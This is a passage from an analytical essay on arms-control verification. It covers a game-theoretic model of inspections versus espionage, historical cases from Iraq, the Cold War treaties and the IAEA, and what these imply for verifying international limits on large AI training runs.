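Secret cheating is deterred if the upper condition holds. This condition is the same as in a closed deal, except that it uses the payoffs that apply once inspectors are inside. The lower condition covers open betrayal, since the monitor might attack using what it has learned, and the builder could expel the inspectors and start arming. If these two options are together worth more than the 20 available, no division of the stakes can keep both states in the deal.

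Suppose that λ is 0.2 and that inspections raise M to 15. The lower condition gives:

1 + 14.25 − 0.2 + 4.75 = 19.8

This is less than 20, so a deal can survive. If inspections raise M above about 15.2, no open deal is possible. At 15.5, for example, the sum is about 20.3. Since τ doesn't appear in this condition, better detection can't make a deal possible when the condition isn't met.

Even at 15, the deal is harder to keep than it would be if the inspectors had learned nothing else. The monitor now insists on at least 15, which leaves the builder at most 5 instead of 6, and with a smaller reward the builder must be monitored more closely. Detection must reach about 58% if the builder loses exactly what the monitor gains, so that N is 2, or about 87% if N stays at 3.

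The speed of arming affects both requirements at once:

| Chance that a period of secret arming succeeds (λ) | Detection needed if inspectors learn nothing else | Highest M at which an open deal can survive |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18% | 16.2 |
| 0.2 | 50% | 15.2 |
| 0.3 | 90% | 14.2 |

So a weapon that a state can build quickly needs more intrusive inspections, but those inspections can reveal less before they tempt the monitor. The third corollary is therefore that when the monitor's own intelligence is too weak, an open deal is possible if and only if some level of inspection is thorough enough to deter the builder without revealing enough to tempt the monitor.

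A commitment problem underlies this, because the monitor can't bind itself not to exploit what its inspectors see. A state may therefore refuse inspectors even if it has nothing to hide about the weapon in question. In Coe and Vaynman's model, when there is no deal, the builder keeps inspectors out to protect its position in a conflict, even though everyone already knows it is arming.

The severity of the trade-off depends partly on the weapon and partly on the state. To verify a ban on producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium in a bomb, inspectors need to visit a few large plants that work slowly. To verify a ban on turning that material into bombs, they might have to visit many military bases, because the work is small-scale, quick and easy to pass off as testing of conventional explosives. Inspectors also reveal less in a country where private firms own the relevant sites and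 newspapers already report on the government than in one where the army runs the factories and the government hides its weaknesses.

### Iraq and the inspectors, 1990–2003

After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its weapons of mass destruction. Resolution 687 linked the lifting of sanctions to disarmament and put the burden of proof on Iraq, according to the Arms Control Association, an American research group. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. But it kept obstructing inspectors, and in 2003 the United States invaded, largely to remove weapons that no longer existed.

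Coe and Vaynman's model rules out a closed deal with Iraq, because λ and W were high and τ was low. Iraq had come close to a nuclear weapon before 1991 without American intelligence realising how close, and it kept the scientists who could restart the programme. It also concealed most of its biological programme for years, and outsiders discovered this only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in a family quarrel.

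Inspections thorough enough to establish whether Iraq was hiding weapons would have endangered Saddam. The United States was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Inspectors needed to see the presidential palaces, which were big enough to hide a weapons programme, and to question the Special Security Office, which had hidden Iraq's weapons. But Saddam lived in the palaces, and the Special Security Office guarded him. Nearly all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved such places, and in captured recordings Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest demand would put the regime at risk. American officials mostly read the obstruction as proof of hidden weapons.

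The recordings are good evidence that Saddam feared the inspectors. The pattern of obstruction is weaker evidence on its own, because the same office kept both kinds of secret and a government hiding weapons would have kept inspectors out of the same places. Obstruction after 1996 is stronger evidence, because Iraq had few weapons secrets left to protect by then.

Other accounts give Saddam additional motives. An article in *The Foreign Service Journal* (2010) describes him as delaying inspectors while his men emptied a site, knowing that the worst he faced was more sanctions and limited air strikes. In the model, that punishment would be too mild to deter him. *Cheater's Dilemma*, in *International Security*, emphasises that Iraq's leaders had to decide how much to admit about their past cheating, and that Saddam struggled to make his own subordinates cooperate. A model that treats a state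 as a single decision-maker cannot represent this internal problem.

Coe and Vaynman go further and claim that without the trade-off, the United States could have satisfied itself that Iraq had disarmed, and there would have been no war. That depends on why the United States invaded. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023) explains that some scholars think the Bush administration mainly wanted to protect the United States from weapons of mass destruction and terrorism, while others think it wanted to preserve American dominance and spread liberal democracy. If the second group is right, proof of disarmament might not have prevented the invasion. The American effort to overthrow Saddam also gave him reason to doubt that compliance would bring any lasting reward, whatever the inspectors saw.

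### Battleships, aircraft and armies

Between the world wars, the great powers limited their largest warships but not their armies or air forces. The Washington and London naval treaties capped these ships' size, total tonnage and gun calibre, and held back naval competition until the mid-1930s. The treaties did not provide for inspections.

Coe and Vaynman regard the naval treaties as closed deals. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and spies and newspapers could follow its progress. The British Admiralty thought it would soon hear of any new battleship, and American and French officials agreed. Small breaches of the tonnage limits might escape notice, but they mattered little.

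Countries with conscription could expand their armies quickly from trained civilians, and factories that made airliners could switch to bombers. Outsiders could not tell how much of a country's aircraft industry was preparing for war, so France insisted on inspections. Britain and the United States refused them. British ministers worried that foreigners would discover how few military supplies the country had left, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". American officials feared that Japan would learn about the defences of the Philippines.

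This is the most convincing of the historical tests, because the same governments, at the same conferences, accepted limits on one kind of weapon and rejected limits on the others. Coe and Vaynman also check a competing explanation that follows from Jervis's theory, that governments tried to limit offensive weapons and keep defensive ones, and find little evidence for it in the records. Governments argued about which weapons were offensive, but each insisted that the ones it relied on were defensive.

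Part of the British evidence does not fit the model well. In the model, inspections are dangerous because the monitor may attack the state it inspects. Britain, however, worried that if French inspectors saw how weak it was, France might stop believing Britain's promise, made under the Locarno treaty, to protect it from Germany. Inspections would still have revealed a damaging secret, but Britain feared losing an ally's confidence more than a French attack.

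The claim that inspections of armies would have worked is also questionable. Coe and Vaynman cite the Allied supervision of Germany after 1918, which British and French officials considered effective. But Germany defied the inspectors and exploited disagreements among the victors, and the supervision lasted barely seven years. As a defeated country, Germany also had far less power to refuse inspections than the great powers that would have had to inspect one another in the 1930s.

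### The Cold War pairs and the 40% claim

Coe and Vaynman compare failed Cold War negotiations with later ones that succeeded. In 1964 the United States proposed to freeze the number of missiles and bombers, with inspections in both countries. The Soviet Union rejected the inspections, and American officials privately decided that they could not accept them either. By 1972 both sides could count missile launchers with spy satellites. They signed SALT I, a closed deal that limited launchers instead of the missiles themselves because launchers were what they could see.

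The other pair concerns intermediate-range missiles, which both sides carried on mobile launchers that satellites could lose track of. In the early 1980s the United States asked for inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same right in American factories. Negotiators later settled on narrower inspections for the 1987 treaty, including scans by a sensor at a Soviet factory gate that could detect a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one.

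Both comparisons fit the theory, but other things changed as well. The 1964 freeze would have left the Soviet Union behind in numbers, which gave it a reason to refuse regardless of what inspections would reveal. By the 1980s inspections had become less intrusive, but the Soviet leadership also accepted them partly because it concluded that its generals were hiding disorganisation rather than military secrets. Nor is an offer of inspections always a costly signal. Coe and Vaynman note that American negotiators sometimes proposed inspections they would not have accepted, expecting the Soviet Union to refuse and take the blame.

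According to Coe and Vaynman, the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40% of all military spending in the past two centuries, after adjusting for inflation. That makes the cases important, but it doesn't show that the trade-off caused 40% of the world's arming, since much of that money would have gone on forces that no negotiator proposed to limit. Coe and Vaynman claim only that the trade-off is common enough to explain a substantial share of failures. Testing even that would require listing every occasion on which rivals considered a deal and judging the trade-off in each case before looking at the result. Instead, they mostly judge how severe the trade-off was from what officials said during the negotiations, and officials who oppose a deal for other reasons may use the risk of spying as an excuse.

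### Is domestic politics a better explanation?

Earlier scholars knew that fear of espionage hindered inspections but considered domestic politics the main obstacle. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks and doves in the United States did disagree about how likely the Soviet Union was to cheat and how much it would matter, but that if inspections had not also risked espionage, both governments could have settled the argument by accepting whatever monitoring the most suspicious faction demanded.

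That reply assumes that some amount of monitoring would satisfy the sceptics. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification to argue that it may not. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check for underground nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, rather than scientific calculations. American opponents of a test ban stressed that a country could muffle an explosion in a large underground cavity. The danger was real, but its importance depended on uncertain assumptions, and opponents could always choose the most alarming ones.

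Fear of espionage alone seems a poor explanation for why the two sides could not agree on a number of inspection visits between three and seven. But domestic politics alone has trouble explaining why governments limited battleships and not bombers, or why American officials backed away from their own inspection proposals once they pictured Soviet inspectors in American factories. Fear of espionage and domestic politics also reinforce each other. In Daley's account, governments restrict access because they fear espionage, and the restrictions leave doubt about compliance. Opponents use that doubt to demand more access, which revives the fear of espionage.

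### The model's terms in an AI agreement

The earlier bargain, in which the United States and China declare their large training runs, can also include a limit on the size of those runs. Each parameter has a counterpart in this version of the bargain.

| Parameter | Counterpart in a limit on training runs |
|---|---|
| λ | The monthly chance that a hidden run produces a model good enough to change the balance of power |
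| τ in a closed deal | The chance that satellites, spies or chip sales records expose the run |
| τ in an open deal | The same chance once inspectors can enter data centres |
| k | The chips, electricity and secrecy that the run requires |
| W − V | The advantage of having the forbidden model over being caught trying |
| S | The money, accidents and sanctions that both sides avoid by not racing |
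| M | What the monitor could gain in a conflict from secrets it learned in data centres |
| δ | How much governments value later years, which falls if they expect AI to settle the competition soon |

λ is the easiest of these to estimate. If a period lasts a month, a λ of 0.1 describes an effort that takes ten months on average, which is close to the 290 days that ten thousand chips would need to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. Twenty thousand chips would take about five months, or a λ of 0.2. With the other values in the example unchanged, doubling the hidden cluster would raise the required monthly chance of detection from 18% to 50%. Converting training time to λ this way is rough, because a training run finishes on a fairly predictable date and a finished model doesn't automatically provide a military advantage.

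A larger cluster is also easier to find by satellite, so a cheater would prefer to spread its chips over several smaller sites if it could still train one model across them.

The value of λ would also change during an agreement. In an example by Gan, the country that is behind could secretly catch up in 12 months at the start of a pause but in only 5.7 months two years later, because it keeps adding chips, so the rate of detection needed to deter it roughly doubles. Inspections in his example cost money but reveal no secrets. If they did reveal secrets, the growth in computing would create a second difficulty, because faster arming also lowers the amount an inspection can safely reveal, as the earlier example shows.

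The model assumes that a state that cheats successfully will reveal its new strength, which may not hold for AI. A state with a new missile usually wants its rival to know, but one whose AI model has found flaws in the rival's computer networks may keep quiet, because the rival would fix them. It could then keep both its new strength and the benefits of the deal, so it would gain more from cheating than the formula suggests. The model also leaves out false alarms. Coe and Vaynman say that a few would make little difference but that frequent ones would make a deal harder to sustain. An ordinary commercial data centre could easily raise suspicion.

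Inspections would help detect cheating. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a simple version in which international inspectors count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to check that none leave. This shows where the chips are but not what they are computing. Daley expects a monitor who wanted to find that out to ask how the chips connect, how busy they are and what the training involves. The monitor could then learn how quickly the inspected country can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are, which sites do military or intelligence work and how a leading laboratory trains its models.

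All of this would raise M, and an inspector who copied a model's weights would raise it further. The country with the better models therefore has more to fear from inspections. During the Cold War, the more open United States usually asked for inspections and the Soviet Union resisted them. If American companies have the more valuable secrets, these roles could partly reverse.

Limits on very large training runs would probably be easier to inspect than limits on adapting finished models for military use, just as making fissile material is easier to inspect than making bombs. Very large training runs need big, expensive sites, many of which belong to private companies. Adapting a finished model takes fewer chips and may happen on a military base. A deal might open commercial data centres and leave military ones closed, much as the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran provided close monitoring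 of reactors and enrichment plants but not of the bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. But a government could then move its forbidden training to a military site.

Better sensors won't necessarily help. In *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), Vaynman argues that technology that improves monitoring can also improve espionage, so added transparency brings larger security risks. States can take satellite photographs without anyone's permission and use them to support a closed deal. Data that a laboratory hands over under an agreement are riskier, because a rival can store them and analyse them later with more capable AI. Daley thinks that even summary reports, combined with figures on electricity use and hiring, could reveal how fast a laboratory is working. Engineers are trying to design checks that reveal only whether the parties are complying.

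In principle, a trusted third party could do the same job by inspecting everything and reporting only whether each side was complying. The CIA's use of the inspectors in Iraq shows why a government might not believe in such an arrangement. Rivals have seldom tried it. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties and found that multilateral treaties relied on an institution's inspectors 47% of the time and bilateral treaties only 5%. The data cover only treaties that states concluded, so they can't show how many others failed because nobody trusted the inspectors.

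Negotiators could also make violations easier to see by banning a broader category of technology. Coe and Vaynman observe that the powers of the 1930s could in theory have banned all motor vehicles, so that nobody had to tell military ones from civilian ones. The AI equivalent would be to ban all large clusters of advanced chips. Satellites might be enough to monitor such a ban, but both countries would give up the commercial and scientific uses of those chips.

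*The Manhattan Trap* concludes that arms control is unlikely to succeed for AI in general because of the trade-off, but has a better chance for superintelligence. For governments that see the race to build superintelligence as a mutual danger, W is small and imperfect monitoring may be enough. In the example where λ is 0.2, a builder that expected to gain 4 from success instead of 13 would not try to arm.

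## How did nuclear arms control deal with cheating?

In Coe and Vaynman's model, a monitor that catches a cheater punishes it at once. In practice, monitors of nuclear agreements caught some serious violations and missed others, and governments rarely responded immediately to the ones that were caught. They could spend years arguing over what to do, and under several agreements they failed to end violations that monitors had found. Edward Ifft, a former American arms control official, considers the response to violations probably the weakest part of verification, and cites North Korea, Iraq and Iran.

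### Three inspections or seven

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958 while they negotiated a permanent ban. Checking a ban on tests above ground was fairly easy, because an explosion in the air spreads radioactive particles that other countries can collect. An underground explosion looks much like an earthquake from a distance, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, often said that three visits a year were enough and that any more would be spying, according to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. American officials suspected the Soviet Union of testing secretly during the pause, which ended when Moscow announced in August 1961 that it was testing again.

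According to a chronology in Time magazine, the United States suggested 20 inspections a year in 1960 and the Soviet Union offered three, an offer it withdrew in November 1961. The Soviet Union renewed the offer after the Cuban Missile Crisis, partly because of a misunderstanding. In October 1962 Arthur Dean, the chief American negotiator, spoke informally in New York with Vasily Kuznetsov, a Soviet deputy foreign minister. In the State Department's *Telegram 3127 from New York*, Dean recalled Kuznetsov asking whether the United States could accept two or three inspections. The Soviet side believed afterwards that the United States would accept two to four. Dean insisted that he had mentioned eight to ten, and pointed out that no interpreter had been present. In December Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy to accept the offer that Dean denied making. Kennedy replied that he was encouraged that the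 Soviet Union accepted inspections in principle.

By early 1963 the two governments had reached the deadlock that Daley describes, with the Soviet Union offering three inspections a year and the United States demanding seven. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, suggested a way out in his *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology*. Almost three-quarters of Soviet earthquakes happened in the Kurile Islands and Kamchatka, remote regions in the far east with few military secrets, so inspectors could investigate most suspicious tremors without threatening Soviet security. Wiesner proposed a five-year quota of 15 inspections anywhere in the Soviet Union and another 10 in the Kuriles, with at most four from the nationwide quota and three from the Kurile quota in any one year. Khrushchev could then have said that he had granted only three a year for the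 country as a whole, while the United States could have carried out seven in a year when it was worried.

The plan fits Daley's view that the numbers were political rather than scientific, but Wiesner also admitted that he could not tell whether the Soviet Union wanted a ban at all. In July 1963 Khrushchev ruled out inspections, and the negotiators dropped underground tests from the treaty. The Limited Test Ban Treaty, which the three governments signed that August, forbids nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and provides for no inspections. Doing without inspections meant accepting a good deal less restraint, since underground tests could continue. American agencies began preparing larger ones the same month.

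*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews the monitoring of nuclear agreements and finds no clear violation of any test ban. The main doubt concerns an ambiguous event in 1979 that may have been a test. Underground explosions have since become much easier to detect, and an international network of about 300 sensor stations picked up all six of North Korea's known tests. The 1996 comprehensive test ban, which the network was built to monitor, has still not entered into force. Better detection answered much of the 1963 objection that underground tests were too hard to verify, but some governments have not ratified the ban for other reasons.

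### A radar in the wrong place

In 1972 the superpowers signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted missile defences, alongside the SALT I limits on missile launchers. To check compliance with both agreements, they relied on national technical means (their own satellites and other sensors), and each promised not to interfere with the other's. Chayes (2021) explains that satellites gave an adequate picture because Cold War nuclear systems were large and stayed in one place.

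The ABM Treaty was meant to stop the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territory, since a government that felt safe from retaliation might be more willing to attack. Satellites cannot count small interceptor missiles in storage, but the large radars that guide them take years to build in the open. The treaty therefore allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards. Building a large radar inland would suggest that a country was preparing a national defence, and the other side would have years to react.

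In July 1983 an American satellite found such a radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia, several years after construction began. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* attributed the delay to cloudy weather and the long Arctic night. Soviet officials claimed that the radar would track objects in space, but they knew it was illegal. In a note of December 1986, which George Washington University has published in translation, Vitaly Katayev conceded that the antenna faced the wrong way under the treaty.

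American officials feared that the Krasnoyarsk radar would direct interceptors in a future war, but the Soviet Union seems to have built it there mainly to save money. In Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019), Krepon draws on a book by two former Soviet experts, Savel'yev and Detinov, to explain the choice. A legal site in the far north, such as Norilsk, would have meant building in brutal weather with no infrastructure. The defence minister and the General Staff chose the cheaper inland site and did not foresee the trouble it would cause. A state may therefore cheat for convenience, without any plan to overturn the military balance, when it expects a violation to have minor consequences.

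For years, the Soviet Union faced few consequences for the radar. The Reagan administration declared it a violation in 1984, but officials disagreed about how to respond. The Pentagon wanted the United States to offset the Soviet gain with violations of its own, while the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wanted old disputes settled before any new agreement. The agency's director, Kenneth Adelman, also said that Soviet violations had not yet harmed American security.

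A staff paper attached to Colin Powell's *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* shows that Reagan's advisers were still debating in July 1988 whether to call the radar a "material breach", a legal term for violating a provision essential to a treaty's purpose. Declaring a material breach would have given the United States grounds to suspend all or part of the treaty, but no agency had proposed doing so, and the administration had no military response planned. Opponents worried that declaring a breach and then doing nothing would look weak. Twenty senators supported the declaration, arguing that the radar's power and inland position suggested it was built for missile defence.

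The paper did contain one effective penalty, which was that the United States would sign no treaty reducing long-range weapons until the Soviet Union dealt with the radar. Gorbachev wanted that treaty, and in July 1988 his government offered to dismantle the radar if the United States kept to the ABM Treaty for another nine or ten years, as the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility* reported. By September 1989 the Soviet government had dropped the condition, and in October the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, publicly admitted the violation. The Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990) reported that demolition was just beginning in May 1990, almost seven years after the first satellite image.

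*Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (Egel and Vaynman, 2021) uses this case to argue that cheating need not end cooperation. The superpowers concluded a treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 1987 while the radar was still standing, and the ABM Treaty survived until the United States withdrew in 2002. That is a fair reading, but this violation was relatively easy to tolerate. The radar was unfinished and could not shoot anything down by itself. Robert Gates of the CIA acknowledged in *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'* that analysts disagreed about how suitable it was for missile defence. Waiting seven years would have been far more dangerous if the violation had been useful as soon as it was complete.

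### How much verification is enough?

No treaty can guarantee that monitors will catch every violation. American officials in the 1970s instead asked for "adequate" verification, and the Reagan administration asked for "effective" verification, which it presented as a higher standard. New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification* quotes a definition of "effective" from Paul Nitze, who negotiated on intermediate-range missiles. Under his definition, verification is effective if the United States can detect any *militarily significant* violation "in time to respond effectively" and so deny the other side the benefit of the violation.

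A violation is militarily significant if it would change what the two sides could do to each other, which a few hidden weapons are likelier to do under a total ban, as Coe and Vaynman point out. The second part of Nitze's definition, usually called *timely warning*, compares two lengths of time:

time hidden + time needed to respond < time the violation takes to bring an advantage

If a forbidden defence system takes eight years to become useful and an adequate response takes three, the other side can respond in time as long as it detects the violation in just under five years. The United States detected the Krasnoyarsk radar late but probably in time to respond, since analysts in 1985 expected the radar to start working in 1987 and a national defence would also have needed interceptors. Gan describes a response window for AI based on the same comparison.

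People have to agree on what goes into the formula, even though it looks technical. James Baker, secretary of state under George H. W. Bush, added a requirement that monitors be able to detect "patterns of marginal violations" that posed no immediate danger. This made the standard stricter, although the weapons had not changed. Krass, a physicist who studied verification in the 1980s, asked what scale of evasion would matter militarily. According to the foreword to his book, disagreements about verification often conceal disagreements about whether arms control is desirable.

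Gallagher's *The Politics of Verification* traces the test-ban debate from Eisenhower to Clinton and finds that American assumptions about verification shaped domestic arguments in ways that hindered stable agreements. Supporters had to build coalitions at home as well as abroad, and verification was one of the things they compromised on. On this account, verification is "adequate" when it is acceptable to enough of the people who could block a treaty.

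Two later treaties show how much the standard for verification could vary. A 2002 treaty on strategic weapons had no verification system of its own. American intelligence concluded that it could not confidently check Russian compliance once an older treaty's inspections ended, but expected Russia to comply anyway because its arsenal was expensive to maintain. Eight years later, some senators insisted that New START include exchanges of missile flight-test data. According to Baker's study, the chief American negotiator, Rose Gottemoeller, thought these were unnecessary for checking compliance, but the treaty included them.

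The Foreign Service Journal (2009) proposes testing both whether a government can detect a violation and whether it has remedies that could reverse the damage in time. The Krasnoyarsk radar case would have had difficulty meeting the second requirement, because the remedy worked only because the Soviet Union wanted something the United States could withhold.

### Inspectors at the factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Each side declared where its missiles were and reported when it destroyed them, and inspectors visited to check. Thirty American inspectors also lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia for thirteen years, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe. The resident inspectors stayed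 outside the buildings, but a fence with sensors made sure that anything large enough to be a banned missile left through a monitored gate, where they could measure it and, if necessary, X-ray it.

This close monitoring covered only a few declared places, so it could not reveal missiles elsewhere. In 1990 East Germany announced that it was getting rid of its SS-23 missiles, a type the Soviet Union had agreed to eliminate. The United States had not known about these missiles, and American officials then discovered that Bulgaria and Czechoslovakia had them too. The Foreign Service Journal (2009) notes that none of the three countries had joined the INF Treaty, so it was not obvious that the Soviet Union had broken it.

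The treaty collapsed over a Russian cruise missile, the 9M729. In 2014, 26 years after the treaty took effect, the United States accused Russia of secretly developing and testing a missile with a forbidden range. Russia replied that the missile's range was within the limits. Resident inspectors had long since left Votkinsk, and the American case depended mainly on national technical means, which can track the flight tests a state needs to make a missile reliable. Baker tentatively judges American monitoring adequate, but notes that the timing of the accusation does not show how soon American intelligence knew about the missile.

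Detection achieved much less here than at Krasnoyarsk, where Gorbachev gave up the radar to get a treaty. Neither the Obama nor the Trump administration accepted the Russian explanation, but five years of complaints did not get Russia to remove the missile. In 2019 the United States announced that it would leave the treaty, and Russia followed. Krepon's explanation, speculative by his own account, is that the Russian General Staff had never liked the concessions Gorbachev made in 1987, and Putin agreed to recover them. Perkovich, in *No Losers*, similarly suggests that Russia may have thought the treaty no longer suited the balance of forces. Putin may therefore have been content to lose the treaty, in which case better evidence would not have saved it.

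The injured side also loses a treaty's benefits when it withdraws. Egel and Vaynman cite the Open Skies Treaty, which let its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another. The United States had complained about Russian compliance since at least 2010, but the flights gave it important information about Russian activity in Ukraine in 2014. Governments can also share what they learn through a treaty more freely than secret intelligence. The United States gave up both advantages when it withdrew from Open Skies.

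### New START and the limits of catching cheats

New START limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The two countries exchanged detailed data on these weapons, and inspectors visited bases to check it. On some visits they counted the warheads on a missile, and the host could put soft covers over the warheads to hide their design. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2020), the treaty's procedures kept what had worked in earlier treaties and dropped what had caused trouble.

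Detailed declarations help even if a state intends to lie. If Russia reported only its total number of missiles, inspectors would have to see much of the country to prove the figure wrong. Once it reports a number for each base, one visit can expose a false entry. Suppose a tenth of the declared entries are false, inspectors choose their sites at random, and a visit always reveals a lie. The chance of finding at least one is:

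1 − 0.9ⁿ

where n is the number of visits. Ten visits give a 65% chance and 28 give about 95%. These are roughly the lowest and highest annual inspection quotas in the American–Russian treaties that Baker reviews. The numbers assume that the host cannot tidy up before the inspectors arrive, which is why the treaties keep the notice short. They also say nothing about weapons at places the state never declared, which satellites and spies have to find.

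Neither the United States nor Russia accused the other of a serious secret violation of New START, and both had completed the required reductions by 2018. But in February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia openly suspended its part in the treaty's data exchanges and inspections. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, ending the legal limits on both arsenals.

A good inspection system can deter a state from secretly breaking a rule, but it gives that state no reason to stay in the agreement. Perkovich observes that Russia has tended to cheat on agreements, while the United States has tended to leave them, as it left the ABM Treaty and the nuclear deal with Iran when the other party was complying. He suspects that cheating is less risky for governments without opposition parties or a free press. A democracy that expects to be exposed may prefer to withdraw, so its partners have to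 worry that it will leave rather than cheat.

### What nuclear inspectors missed in Iraq and found in North Korea

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires members without nuclear weapons to accept *safeguards*, the monitoring system of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). A state declares its nuclear material and the places that hold it. Inspectors weigh, count and sample the material, and leave seals and cameras to show whether anyone has touched it between visits.

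The IAEA quantifies both timely warning and military significance. It aims to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly the material for one bomb, which it sets at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. For the most sensitive material, it aims for a 90–95% chance of detection. It inspects every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly a state could turn the material into a weapon. Critics say that a bomb needs less material than the IAEA assumes and that enrichment plants now work faster than they did when the agency set these intervals.

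These calculations apply to declared material. Iraq evaded them by working in undeclared buildings, some next to the sites inspectors were visiting. Inspectors discovered how close Iraq had come to a bomb only after the Gulf War of 1991. The system's founders had not simply overlooked this possibility. Baker collects several explanations from experts, who usually give little evidence for them. According to these experts, negotiators expected intelligence agencies to find secret plants, thought most states could not build a complete production chain, and believed governments would not let inspectors look wherever they wanted.

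Monitoring succeeded in North Korea. The first inspections under its safeguards agreement, in 1992, showed that it had produced more plutonium than it admitted. Diplomacy followed, but North Korea eventually announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons. Inspectors had missed Iraq's nuclear programme, but a war stopped it before Iraq could build a bomb. Nobody was willing to go that far to stop North Korea.

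The failure in Iraq led the IAEA to improve its inspections. It began to use powers it had neglected, such as swabbing surfaces for traces of nuclear material. It also drafted the Additional Protocol, a further agreement that lets inspectors visit many more places, often at 24 hours' notice. More than half of the states concerned have adopted it. At three suspected sites in Iran, the IAEA used these powers to find uranium particles that the Iranian government struggled to explain. Iran cooperated only to a limited extent, so the IAEA could not learn exactly what had happened there. Inspectors still depend on intelligence agencies for most of their leads on secret sites.

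According to Baker, seven states pursued nuclear weapons while they were members of the treaty, and none acquired them before leaving it. The IAEA deserves only part of the credit. A war exposed Iraq's programme, and Israel bombed a building in Syria years before the IAEA concluded that it had very likely been a reactor. But no state is known to have diverted nuclear material from declared plants on a significant scale, so inspections probably made that unattractive.

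### The ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. It has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme, partly inside an organisation that claimed to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The United States voiced its suspicions the following year but had no right to inspect the site. A Soviet scientist who defected to Britain in 1989 revealed much of the programme's scale, and Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, acknowledged the violation in 1992. The breach was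 far larger than the Krasnoyarsk radar and had lasted for most of two decades.

The missing inspections explain only part of this. They would have helped after Sverdlovsk, when the United States had a specific place and a specific suspicion. In a similar nuclear case, the IAEA can ask to visit the site and can report a state that refuses. But a weapons laboratory uses much of the same equipment as a vaccine laboratory, and neither needs anything as conspicuous as a missile silo. The convention lacked inspections partly because negotiators did not know how to make them work.

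### What the comparisons show, and how far they reach

Baker concludes that the strongest monitoring system in each of three groups of nuclear agreements has had no known major failure. The groups are safeguards with the Additional Protocol, the American–Russian treaties with inspections, and the test bans. These systems detected the few serious violations that anyone is known to have attempted against them, while their weaker predecessors failed several times. Baker admits that violations that stayed secret would not appear in the record, and that the Additional Protocol has hardly been tested. Neither side has tried to exceed the limits of the American–Russian treaties by a large margin. Good monitoring may have deterred such attempts, but Russia may also not have wanted to pay for more weapons.

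The study was an early attempt to apply this history to AI. It considers rules on training that uses thousands of specialised chips, with mechanisms on the chips to help verify how developers use them. For each obstacle, Baker asks whether a nuclear agreement overcame one at least as difficult. The superpowers shared the locations of their nuclear bases, which might reassure states worried about revealing the locations of data centres. Inspections could cost about as much as nuclear safeguards, for which the IAEA had about $150 million in 2022. Strong systems also grew out of weak ones. Safeguards began with research reactors, and the superpowers accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones.

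Baker's optimism depends on engineers first developing affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets, and on governments setting up a limited system that they can expand later. Even then, the comparison with nuclear arms control is limited, because negotiators overcame each obstacle in some nuclear agreement, while an AI agreement might face all of them at once. It also took frightening events to create the political will for nuclear arms control. The Cuban Missile Crisis did so for the first treaties, and Iraq's nuclear program did so for stronger safeguards.

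In *Trust but Quantify* (2026), Wan, Miars and colleagues at Uppsala University compared agreements more systematically, using a database of verification provisions to score 31 of them from 0 to 100. They gave the most weight to the number of verification mechanisms and the depth of inspectors' access, and somewhat less to whether inspections happen automatically and how much of a weapon's life they cover. The table shows some of their scores alongside each agreement's history.

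| Agreement | Verification score | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| START I | 58.7 | No accusation of a serious secret violation |
| New START | 56.8 | No such accusation, but Russia suspended its participation and the treaty expired |
| INF Treaty | 53.7 | The United States accused Russia of building a banned missile, and both left |
| 2015 Iran nuclear deal | 48.8 | The United States withdrew while Iran was complying |
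| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.8 | The Soviet Union ran a large secret programme |

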